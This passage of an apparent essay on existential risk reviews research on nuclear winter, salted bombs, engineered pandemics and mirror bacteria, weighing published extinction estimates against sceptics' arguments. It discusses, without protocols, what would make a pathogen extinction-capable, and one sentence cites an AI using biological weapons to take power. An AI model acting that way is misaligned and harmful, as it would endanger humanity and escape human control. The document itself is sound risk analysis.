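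The losses vary widely between countries. In year 2, the food supply falls by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, but by about 65% in India, where the climate is warmer to begin with. Under the study's rationing rule, a third of India's present supply would still feed several hundred million people. Australia does best because wheat would supply about half its calories once trade stopped, and its modelled wheat harvest either grows or shrinks only slightly. New Zealand also suffers less than most. Xia and colleagues warn that Australia and New Zealand would probably receive many refugees.

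Sharing the food equally would not save everyone in this case. The average person in 2010 had 2,855 kilocalories a day available, and a 77% cut would leave about 650, a third of what the study counts as enough. The survivors in the model live because food is not shared equally. After a smaller war, even one that produced 47 teragrams of soot, there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the livestock feed, wasted nothing and distributed food fairly around the world, though Xia and colleagues do not expect them to.

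The estimate of five billion deaths could be too low or too high even if 150 teragrams is right. The calculation stops at the end of year 2, before harvests reach their lowest point, and leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, killing frosts, the loss of pollinators and extra ultraviolet light. Soot would damage the ozone layer, and *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, a 2014 study, estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would destroy 20% to 50% of the ozone over populated areas. The estimate of deaths could be too high because Xia and colleagues assume that farmers do not change what or where they plant, and leave out foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein from methane-eating bacteria.

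Switching crop varieties could help if farmers had the right seed. In 2025 a Penn State team led by Yuning Shi modelled maize under similar amounts of soot and found that production would fall by about 80% in the worst case. Planting varieties that ripen in shorter, cooler seasons raised production by about 10% compared with making no change. That gain would keep many people alive, but it is much smaller than the loss. The team suggested preparing kits of suitable seed for each region beforehand, because nobody could breed and distribute new varieties in the first year after the war. Moving farms towards the equator would also be difficult, because much of the suitable land there already has crops or forest on it.

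### Would the soot rise high enough?

The most direct challenge to these models is *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, a 2018 paper by Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke for an exchange of 100 15-kiloton weapons between India and Pakistan, where earlier studies had assumed the result. The simulated fires produced 3.7 teragrams of soot, not far below the usual 5, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

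They also ran their climate model with 5 teragrams of soot placed at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, and the cooling was similar to what earlier studies had found. So the two groups largely agree about what soot does once it is high in the atmosphere, but disagree about how it gets there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise traces the dispute to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow the bombs.

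Robock and his colleagues replied that the area Reisner's group simulated had too little fuel, more like a suburb than a dense city, and too much wind for a firestorm to form. The simulation covered only 40 minutes. It also used dry air, so it left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which can push smoke much higher.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, Reisner's group reported further simulations with a range of fuel loads. They said that their wind of 2.4 metres per second was slow enough for a firestorm, and that 40 minutes was long enough because most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere rises early. They agreed that the effect of condensation needs more research and that their fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. They had also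 counted all the burned fuel as soot, which overstates the amount.

The argument from concrete is reasonable for the war they modelled, but it doesn't settle what would happen in a US–Russia war. Many American houses are built of wood, and Hiroshima, a largely wooden city, burned in a firestorm in 1945. Larger weapons would also set fire to larger areas at once. Ladish finds Reisner's side more persuasive and expects its methods would show much less cooling in a full-scale war too, but he notes that the group has not published such an analysis.

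Researchers also disagree about how long the soot would last. The 2014 ozone study estimates that soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its original amount. Cheung and colleagues, using a Canadian climate model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before, estimate about three and a half years for the soot that reaches the highest layer they track. After ten years, 32% of the soot would remain at the slower rate and 6% at the faster one. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a 2020 study that modelled individual fire plumes, similarly estimates that the effects of an India–Pakistan war would last about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work.

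Cheung and colleagues modelled 12 to 24 teragrams of soot, which they consider plausible for a war that uses only part of the arsenals. More than two-thirds of the soot disappeared in the first year. With 12 teragrams, the world's surface was on average about 0.4 degrees warmer in the first northern summer, because the heated air above radiated more heat downward, and it cooled afterwards. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 teragrams more than tripled the cooling in years 6 to 15, from 0.17 to 0.62 degrees, because a thicker soot cloud absorbs more sunlight and more of it rises above the reach of rain. Small wars may therefore be milder than one would estimate by scaling down the 150-teragram case in proportion. The model has a coarse stratosphere and becomes unstable above about 40 teragrams, so they could not use it to simulate the largest war.

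### How many cities would burn

The 150-teragram scenario also assumes that generals and presidents would choose to use 4,400 weapons on urban targets. That is more than the roughly 3,570 that the United States and Russia together now have deployed. The two countries could draw on stored warheads, but only if those survived the first hours of the war.

Rodriguez estimated what the United States and Russia would target. She expects each side to strike the other's nuclear forces first, the United States with about 1,300 weapons and Russia with about 1,100. She puts the chance that Russia would attack American cities at 7% to 81%, and the chance that the United States would attack Russian cities at roughly half that. If cities were attacked, she thinks the most likely number of detonations is between 1 and 20, with a smaller chance of hundreds. Her model produces an average of about 30 teragrams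 of smoke across all these possibilities, with an 11% chance of more than 50.

Rodriguez's average of 30 teragrams is a little misleading, though, because it falls between two very different kinds of war. By her figures, a war that spared the cities would produce less than 10 teragrams, not counting fires in places such as Washington and Moscow, while heavy attacks on both countries' cities would produce about 70. Almost all the danger comes from a war that burns the cities. Rodriguez also assumes that the nuclear-winter modellers are right, so her figures include no reduction for the Los Alamos results. She expects severe hunger, with 36% to 96% of humanity killed.

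Ladish adds that military planners know about nuclear winter and can take cities off their target lists. He has spoken to American officials who are aware of the risk. But the plans are secret, and as far as outsiders know, American plans still target cities in some circumstances. A government that has just lost its capital may also care less about the climate than its planners did in peacetime.

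In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent review of the evidence on the atmospheric effects of plausible nuclear wars, excluding fallout (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) defines a large war as one with 2,000 warheads. It criticises older studies that assumed tens of thousands of high-yield weapons or the use of whole arsenals, and considers it more likely that countries would use about half of theirs.

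The committee did no modelling, gave no new estimate of soot, and did not link its scenarios to particular outcomes. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the harvests, and that fires, emissions and human behaviour are the least certain parts. Researchers know little about how much flammable material a modern city contains, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much soot rain would wash out. The committee asked agencies to organise a comparison in which different teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists have long done for global warming.

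If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 warheads on cities would produce about 68 teragrams. The true figure might be higher, because the first weapons would hit the places with the most to burn, or lower, because many of the 2,000 would be aimed at military targets. It seems possible that a US–Russia war would put 150 teragrams into the stratosphere, but that is near the upper end of the range. A total of 30 teragrams or less seems at least as likely.

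### The argument that nobody would survive

The astronomer Carl Sagan was one of the five scientists who introduced the theory of nuclear winter in 1983. That December, he and a large group of biologists led by Paul Ehrlich wrote in *Science* that they could not rule out the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. They reasoned that survivors would face cold, darkness, hunger, radiation and poisonous smoke at the same time, followed by strong ultraviolet light when the sky cleared, and that the damage might extend to the Southern Hemisphere.

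Steven Starr, who has worked with Physicians for Social Responsibility, later revived the argument using the newer climate models. In the 150-teragram case, temperatures in the farmland of North America and Eurasia would fall below freezing every day for a year or more. He concluded that most people and large animals would starve, in a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

The argument that nuclear war could cause human extinction is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, because nuclear winter would affect every group of survivors at the same time. Stored food would run out before the worst harvests. The crop models omit many things that would make farming harder, and the places that do best in them import fuel, medicines and spare parts from places whose economies would have collapsed. The cold might also outlast the soot, because snow and ice reflect sunlight and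 enough of them would keep the world colder. The National Academies committee names long-lasting ice-age conditions as a possible result.

For humans to go extinct, however, cold and hunger would have to kill everyone, including people in coastal Australia and New Zealand and fishing communities in the tropics. Sagan's group wrote when the superpowers had several times as many warheads as today, and before models could show how much milder the nuclear winter might be in the Southern Hemisphere. Starr's conclusion that *most* people would die agrees with Xia and colleagues, but in Xia and colleagues' worst case more than a billion people would still have food in year 2. If 99% of them then died, more than ten million would be left.

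Ice-age conditions would be terrible for farming, but people lived through the last ice age on several continents without metal tools. Ladish also argues that humans cope well with extremes of climate. The first few years would be more dangerous than the long cold, because nearly everyone now depends on farms and would have to find another way to eat before stored food ran out.

### Why the modellers thought extinction unlikely

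Luke Oman and Alan Robock, two of the three scientists who modelled the 150-teragram case with a modern climate model in a 2007 study, did not expect nuclear winter to cause human extinction. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, asked Oman how likely that case was to leave no survivors. According to Ladish, Oman put the probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

Oman compared a nuclear war to the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which he thought had changed the climate about as much and for about as long. Our ancestors survived it with far less technology. He expected people to live on fish and less productive farming, with little fuel or fertiliser. He gave the most weight to the Southern Hemisphere, because most of the soot would start in the north and places such as New Zealand would cool less. Robock thought extinction unlikely for a similar reason, that people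 in Australia and New Zealand would have better chances.

Oman had never made an estimate like this before, and he thought his figure for Toba's effect on the climate was among its weakest parts. If Toba had cooled the world much less than he assumed but still nearly wiped out humanity, the risk from nuclear winter would be significantly higher. Later evidence against a near-extinction at Toba removes some of that concern. It also makes Toba a less informative test, since surviving a mild event is little evidence that people would survive a severe one.

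Oman's estimate is probably too low, even on his own assumptions. He put the chance that the Southern Hemisphere would fare materially worse than the model predicts at 1% to 5%. Suppose it is 1%, with a 1 in 10 chance that everyone dies in that case. That alone makes the risk of extinction 1 in 1,000, ten times the top of his range. His range can be right only if some people would almost certainly survive even a much harsher southern winter. That may be true, given how few survivors are needed, but a single comparison with a volcano is not enough to establish it.

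Ladish puts the chance that a full-scale war causes extinction below 1%. Rodriguez puts it at 1% to 10% for a war that kills 90% of people. Her estimate is much higher than Oman's, partly because she considers what happens to survivors over a generation without working infrastructure, while he was thinking mainly about the climate. All three estimates assume that the war happens, but only Ladish's allows for wars that cause little or no nuclear winter.

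### Far larger arsenals and salted bombs

These judgements apply to the weapons that exist now, and governments could build others. The US Department of Defense has predicted that China's growing stockpile will include about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, which would raise the number of cities that could burn. When Shulman asked Oman about arsenals a hundred times larger, Oman agreed that they would make a difference, but said the damage would grow more slowly than the number of weapons because there are only so many cities. He thought that, past a certain point, spreading the war to the Southern Hemisphere would matter more than adding weapons. Soot from burning cities in Australia, Brazil and South Africa would darken the places where people otherwise have the best chance of surviving.

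Fallout has no such limit, since a ground burst makes it from soil and bomb material wherever the bomb explodes. By Ladish's figure of 8,000 square kilometres per one-megaton burst, about 18,600 perfectly spaced bursts could cover all the land on Earth. Their total explosive power would be more than seven times that of today's American and Russian arsenals combined. Even then, ordinary fallout would weaken within weeks, so people with deep shelters and stored food could outlast it.

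A salted bomb is surrounded with a material that becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons from the explosion, and is meant to produce fallout that lasts too long for people to wait out in a shelter. The physicist Leo Szilard described the idea in a radio discussion in February 1950 to warn that hydrogen bombs could be made to kill everyone on Earth. The usual example of the material is cobalt, which turns into cobalt-60, with a half-life of about 5.3 years. More than a quarter of the cobalt-60 would remain after ten years, so a shelter with a month of food would not be enough.

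Long-lived fallout gives a weaker dose each hour than the same quantity of short-lived fallout, because its atoms release their energy more slowly. To make the whole planet deadly for years, a country would need an enormous amount of it, and wind may not carry it everywhere. Ladish expects this to cost about as much as today's largest arsenals while serving no military purpose, which is probably why nobody has deployed such weapons in large numbers. Russia has claimed to have a 100-megaton underwater weapon and has suggested that it could spread lasting radiation, but a few of these would contaminate only coastal areas.

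A government that wanted to win or deter a war would have little reason to pay for thousands of salted bombs, since the fallout would kill its own people too. The buyer would have to want a threat that nobody could survive, or want everybody dead.

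## An engineered pandemic

An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that people have deliberately altered or designed. Unlike the cold of a nuclear winter, which would reach every group of survivors, a disease usually needs a person to carry it to them. Whether an engineered pandemic could end humanity depends on which limits on natural disease its designers could remove.

### The limits on natural disease

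To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. If it reaches a share *a* of a population of *N* people and kills a share *d* of those it reaches, *N*(1 − *ad*) people survive. With 8.3 billion people, a disease that killed everyone it reached but missed 1% of humanity would leave 83 million alive. If *a* and *d* were both 99.9%, about 17 million would survive.

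The 1918 influenza came much closer to the reach needed for human extinction than to the deadliness. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), it spread to virtually every human community and killed more than 50 million people, about 3% of those then alive. But American Samoa, which closed its ports, recorded no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

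The epidemics in the Americas after 1492 were far deadlier, because several new diseases arrived among people with no immunity to any of them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that, in the north-east, the Massachusett lost 86% of their people, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. War, hunger and displacement made these losses worse, so the figures don't measure the effect of infection alone. There are still Abenaki today, and a 98% loss worldwide would leave 166 million people. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* notes that whole societies have recovered from pandemics that killed as many as half their members.

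Disease has rarely driven other species extinct either. Biologists who reviewed the plant and animal extinctions recorded since 1500 found that disease had contributed to only 3.7% of them, often alongside other causes. Among mammals, the one fairly well-established case is a rat that lived only on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. The rat had no way to leave that small island, whereas humans live on every continent and thousands of islands.

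Several things protect a large, scattered population. Some people carry rare genetic resistance, and others avoid the sick once they see what is happening. Evolution may also help, since a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly often has less chance to spread, although this is not true of every disease.

Our own history also limits how high the natural risk can be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be less than one in a trillion. At 0.1% it would be about 5%. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes a passage in which Toby Ord sets the upper limit at roughly 0.1% per century. Ord adds that the record is a weaker guide now, because we live closer together and travel more than our ancestors, though we also have vaccines and hospitals.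 He thinks most of the remaining natural risk comes from an unrecoverable collapse.

### Which limits engineering could remove

According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, no existing disease combines the worst known reach, deadliness and resistance to treatment, but separate diseases show that each is possible. Natural selection is unlikely to combine these traits, because a pathogen gains no advantage from killing everyone, but a human designer might intend that outcome. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, likewise think that an engineered pathogen could conceivably escape the usual trade-off between deadliness and spread.

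The designer of a pathogen could also try to make it overcome medical defences. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing the world's health systems up to international standards would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anything capable of causing extinction would probably have been designed to overcome those defences.

It's much less clear that anyone could make such an agent work. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out how much biologists still don't understand. A single gene can affect several traits, and many traits depend on several genes, so a change that improves one property may spoil another. A released agent would also keep evolving, and selection would favour the strains that spread best, whether or not they still did what the designer wanted.

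Distance is harder to overcome through engineering, because it is not a property of the pathogen. An infection that passes only between people needs someone to carry it from place to place, however deadly it is.

### Wildfire and stealth

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed public account of how an engineered pandemic could bring down civilisation. It describes two scenarios, "wildfire" and "stealth".

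In a wildfire pandemic, everyone can see the danger. The disease is very deadly and so contagious that it infects most essential workers despite the precautions now available to them. Vaccines would come too late. It took 586 days to develop vaccines against COVID-19 and deliver them to a billion people. The US government hopes to have vaccines widely available within 130 days of identifying a future threat, but the Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days.

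Governments would have to order people to stay at home, but a lockdown only works while workers keep delivering food, water and power. If too many of them die, fall ill or refuse to risk infecting their families, some households run out of supplies. People then go out for food and spread the disease, which drives more workers away. Gopal and colleagues stress that fear alone could start this cycle, even while the number of cases was falling. They estimate that losing the workers who make and distribute fertiliser would by itself cause three billion people to starve.

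In a stealth pandemic, the infection spreads around the world while causing mild symptoms or none, and the serious harm begins years later. Even if scientists spotted it early, they would have to persuade governments to take expensive measures against a disease that had not put anyone in hospital. By the time anyone became seriously ill, most people might already be infected. Gopal and colleagues don't claim to know how people would then behave. Some might work together to save what they could, and others might give up, so the prospect of a treatment could be important for keeping order.

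Both scenarios end with societies collapsing, which is far short of extinction. A wildfire pandemic would tend to die out as travel stopped, and subsistence farmers would be less exposed than city dwellers to the failure of shops and power stations. The stealth scenario is more worrying as an extinction risk, because the disease could reach remote places before anyone knew to close the border. But to cause extinction it would still have to kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected, and researchers who discovered it early would have years to look for a cure.

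Gopal and colleagues think countries could prepare for either scenario, mostly with existing technology. Essential workers would need protective equipment much better than ordinary masks, and buildings would need cleaner air. Routine genetic monitoring could detect an unfamiliar infection before it made people ill.

### Several agents at once

According to Gopal and colleagues, a natural pandemic has killed at least a million people about once every 33 years. An attacker could release more pandemic agents at once than would normally appear in a century. Doctors would need a different test, treatment and vaccine for each, and people who recovered from one would still be vulnerable to the rest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also think the worst attacks could come from stockpiles of several pathogens, and the losses in the Americas show how deadly a combination of diseases can be.

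Adding more diseases to an attack would do most to overcome immunity and medicine, and much less to overcome isolation. If two diseases each spared a random 1% of people, only one person in 10,000 would escape both, and 83 million survivors would become 830,000. But survival would not be random. Genetic resistance to one disease may be useless against another, while living on an island that no ship visits protects against both. If just 0.1% of humanity were out of reach of every infected traveller, more than eight million people would survive any number of diseases. Good respirators would also work against more than one airborne agent.

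### From 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 50

Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed to estimate the risk of human extinction by disease to judge whether preventing it was worth the money. They had no past cases to count, so they used a survey, a risk assessment of laboratory research, and casualty figures from past attacks and wars.

| Starting point | Chance of extinction in a century |
|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 1 in 50 (by 2100) |
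| Accidents and misuse in laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Past terrorism | 1 in 7,000 |
| Past wars | 1 in 20,000 |

The highest figure comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.05% for a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that these answers were probably subjective and unreliable. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes may also be more worried about them than other experts are.

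The laboratory estimate starts from a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that an accident in certain American research would start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that only a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. That gives a yearly chance of a pandemic between 0.016% and 0.8%. Finally, they assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse. They call this number "somewhat arbitrary", and the final estimate is directly proportional to it.

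Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power law for terrorism and war, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. They put the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people at *x*<sup>−0.5</sup>, so attacks that kill at least 100 people are about a third as common as attacks that kill at least ten. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion is 0.000014. They assumed one biological attack a year and a 10% chance that such a death toll would eventually lead to extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. For wars, they used an exponent of −0.41 and assumed one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons caused the deaths, and again a 10% chance of extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 0.5 in a million.

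This method has problems at both ends of the curve. At the low end, many of the incidents used to estimate a rate of one attack a year were hoaxes, threats or attempts that hurt nobody. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the Gryphon report killed anyone. If the curve should apply only to deadly attacks, the estimate for terrorism is about forty times too high. At the high end, the curve has no upper limit, so it implies that more than three-quarters of the attacks that kill over five billion people would kill over 8.3 billion, which is more people than exist.

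The 10% chance of extinction is also debatable. Rodriguez put the risk below 1 in 10,000 if half of humanity died but buildings and climate were unharmed. Five billion deaths would be 60% of today's population, so 10% makes sense only if most attacks that kill more than five billion people kill far more.

The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the numbers rough guesses and say the true risk could be orders of magnitude away from all of them. They also think that estimates based on past data miss the main danger, which is that future technology may let many more people build advanced weapons. This is a fair reason to distrust the low figures, but it isn't evidence for the high one.

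### Why the sceptics think the risk is tiny

Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that writers who give a high risk of extinction from disease have not adequately justified it. He mainly criticises Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. He says that most imaginable events have an extremely small chance of ending humanity, so anyone who claims a chance of several per cent needs a detailed argument. He finds that Ord mostly lists facts that sceptics already accept, such as past laboratory accidents and falling costs in biotechnology, without showing how they lead to extinction. He also considers Millett and Snyder-Beattie's much lower figures poorly supported.

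He also gives reasons for optimism. Measures such as closing workplaces and restricting travel may have reduced the number of COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. A thousand-page report for the US government on risky pathogen research considered no outbreak with more than 80 million deaths. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed about 9,000 scientists, but one leading expert concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

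Thorstad is equally doubtful about amateurs and terrorists. He cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. They expect any real attack to use a far from ideal pathogen and a crude way of spreading it.

The physician Amesh Adalja, drawing on his work on infectious disease, reaches a similar conclusion in *Chapter 1* of a book he began on the subject, where he agrees with "most experts who do not think an extinction event is possible". To cause extinction, an infection must first cause a pandemic, which most microbes cannot do because they don't pass efficiently between people. It must then overcome an immune system that evolved among microbes, as well as people's growing ability to invent drugs and vaccines. In *Chapter 3*, Adalja adds that people can interrupt most other routes of infection more easily than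 spread from person to person, because they can avoid a food or an animal once they know it is the source.

Adalja also thinks exaggerating the danger makes the public trust health officials less and draws attention away from more ordinary work that would save lives.

Some of these arguments are weaker for a designed disease than for a natural one. The immune system evolved to deal with the microbes our ancestors met, and a designer would try to get around it. The figure of 80 million deaths is for ordinary influenza escaping from a laboratory. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite other researchers who think some modified pathogens could kill up to a billion people. Even that would leave more than seven billion alive. The Soviet programme is good evidence that biological weapons are hard to make, but its scientists wanted weapons an army could use, and an uncontrollable pandemic would have been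 useless to an army.

Readers raised other objections under Thorstad's post. He had written that nobody would expect even one existential catastrophe from 10,000 repeats of COVID-19. One commenter replied that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier. Another said that we can't infer much about what amateur biologists might be able to do in 2085 from what they can do today. Thorstad's claim that most experts share his doubts has also met resistance, because one of the instalments he bases it on cites only two papers and a panel of four people. Nobody seems to have made a convincing case for a risk of several per cent, but there has been too little careful work on either side to conclude that the risk is negligible.

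### Who would want everyone dead

Torres (2016) points out in *Agential Risks* that a dangerous technology also needs somebody to use it, deliberately or by mistake. Kallenborn and Ackerman think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They take comfort in how much harder this would be for one person than for a group. A group needs a shared belief, and few beliefs could persuade several people to help kill everybody, including themselves.

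Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three kinds of ideology that might motivate people to try to cause human extinction. Some religious and political movements want to destroy a corrupt world so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists think other species would be better off without us. And some philosophers have considered the view that only reducing suffering matters, which could in theory justify ending all human life. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this last view.

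The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Some of its several thousand members had training in chemistry and biology, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say it wanted these weapons in order to cause extinction. Thorstad says this is false. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a plan to start an apocalyptic war from which the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, would emerge as a new Christ. That plan required survivors, and Aum's followers expected to be among them.

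The other examples have similar problems. R.I.S.E., a radical environmental group, hoped to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the planet with a few of its own members. The Gaia Liberation Front called for human extinction, but it is known for a manifesto rather than any attack, and it apparently never tried to make such weapons. The one group that tried hard to make them expected to survive.

This only partly supports the sceptics. A group that wants to kill everyone except its own members could easily fail to protect them. The known groups also existed when very few people had the necessary skills, and that may change. Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* predicts that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will have access to the information needed to start a pandemic on their own. AI could increase that number, though Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*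 reports that informed people still disagree about how much to worry.

A rough calculation shows why both sides can sound reasonable. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,300 people worldwide, would kill everyone if they could. If 50,000 people have the ability, and ability has nothing to do with motive, the chance that even one person has both is about 5%, and starting a pandemic is still far easier than causing extinction. But motive and ability are not independent. Someone determined enough can spend years learning, and Aum recruited people who already had scientific training.

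Governments have far more resources than any cult. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the US State Department believes Russia and North Korea still have active biological weapons programmes. He and Millett found no evidence that any state had tried to build a biological weapon that threatened all of humanity, but they thought one might do so as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that states already have nuclear weapons for that purpose, and can aim them. A government that built such a weapon would presumably want to protect its own population first, and if that protection worked, there would be survivors.

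Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists could theoretically destroy humanity but are extremely unlikely to do so in the near to medium term. They can support this judgement best for the near term, because the risk then depends on what people can do with today's biology.

### Who would escape infection

Some communities already live apart from the rest of the world. IFLScience's *Silent Ongoing Genocide* reports that the campaign group Survival International has counted 196 uncontacted peoples. The best known are the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. They kill almost everyone who lands there, according to Scientific American's *The American Killed by Asian Islanders Hoped to Save Their Souls*, and this has protected them from the diseases that devastated neighbouring peoples. Sapiens' *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone* explains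 that Indian officials used to visit with gifts but stopped in the 1990s, after it became clear that contact could start an epidemic.

This kind of isolation is less secure than it looks. In 2020, at least five of the Great Andamanese, who live in the same archipelago, tested positive for COVID-19 (Sidiki, 2020). Survival International says 96% of uncontacted peoples face threats from mining, logging and other extraction, which bring in outsiders. These communities also have little immunity to common diseases, so one visitor could do enormous harm. Most are small, and if they were the only survivors, humanity might be close to the minimum viable population.

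The island nations that Boyd and Wilson ranked as refuges have a better chance. Several Pacific states prevented COVID-19 from spreading locally until 2022, but they had warning, which they would not have in a stealth pandemic. The forum post *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* also lists people in shelters as likely survivors. Anyone who isolated before the infection arrived would have a chance if they had enough food and stayed isolated until it had died out elsewhere.

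Snyder-Beattie has become more doubtful that disease could kill everyone directly. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, he says that most of the existential risk probably comes from indirect routes, such as a pandemic that leaves too few people to rebuild industry, or an AI that uses biological weapons to take power. He thinks more than 95% of the existential risk from biology comes from agents that attack human bodies. Because these agents must get inside a person to do harm, he favours physical barriers over a separate vaccine for every possible threat. He says existing respirators and air filters could protect a household, and equipping tens of millions of people might be affordable. He worries less about attacks on crops, partly because we could already make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions of people alive.

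He makes an exception for infections that people catch from their surroundings. Avoiding other people is a good defence against a disease that only people carry, but would do little against an organism that persisted in soil and dust and could infect anyone who went outside unprotected.

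## Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of all known life. They are the best-known candidate for an infection that people could catch from soil and dust. In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), summarises a 299-page technical report. Some of the group had long hoped to create such an organism themselves, and most of them at first doubted that the risk was serious.

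### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. The two forms have the same parts in the same order, but no amount of turning will make one match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Simpler molecules such as carbon dioxide are identical to their mirror images, so they have no handedness.

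Living things almost always use only one form of each molecule. Cells build proteins from 20 standard amino acids. Of these, 19 have a handedness, and all 19 are left-handed. The sugars in DNA and RNA are right-handed. The molecules in a cell work by fitting together, so a protein that binds a right-handed molecule usually cannot bind its left-handed mirror image. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of glucose. People can taste the left-handed form, but their bodies cannot use it, and someone once patented it as a calorie-free sweetener.

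Nobody knows why life has this arrangement. Chemical reactions outside living things usually produce both forms. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, finds no convincing evidence that the familiar forms of proteins and DNA work better than their mirror images, and treats the shared handedness as a sign that all known life has a common origin. If so, an early ancestor happened to use one set of forms and every later organism inherited it. Mirror bacteria could come only from a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and a single reversed protein would no longer fit the molecules around it.

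A cell with every molecule reversed should work, because all its parts would still fit each other. Adamala and colleagues expect a mirror bacterium kept by itself to behave exactly like the ordinary strain it was based on, as long as it had suitable food. The danger would come from contact with ordinary life.

### From a single cell to a global infection

Much of what ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but some nutrients have no handedness. Many bacteria, including the common gut species *E. coli*, grow well in the laboratory on such nutrients alone, so their mirror images should too. Although the experiments used ordinary bacteria, this is a strong inference because it relies only on the symmetry between the two forms. Adamala and colleagues also say that many natural environments, including the bodies of animals and plants, contain enough of these nutrients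 for common bacteria to grow. It is less certain that a mirror bacterium could get enough of them while competing with other organisms.

The argument about immunity has some experimental support. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit molecules of a particular handedness. They cut up the bacteria's proteins and show the pieces to other cells, which help start antibody production. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. But the experiments tested separate molecules, and nobody has exposed an animal to a whole mirror bacterium. Researchers know less about immunity in plants and invertebrates, though it seems to have similar limits.

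Timothy Hand, an immunologist who signed the warning, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that the body may not start making them if it never detects the infection (Ornes 2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, MIT Technology Review).

Mirror bacteria might not need the special adaptations that ordinary disease-causing bacteria often need to invade a particular host. Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues expect mirror bacteria to enter in the same way and, if nothing cleared them, to multiply until they harmed or killed the host. This could happen in very different species. There is good evidence that bacteria cross these barriers, but it is an inference that mirror bacteria would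 then cause a fatal infection.

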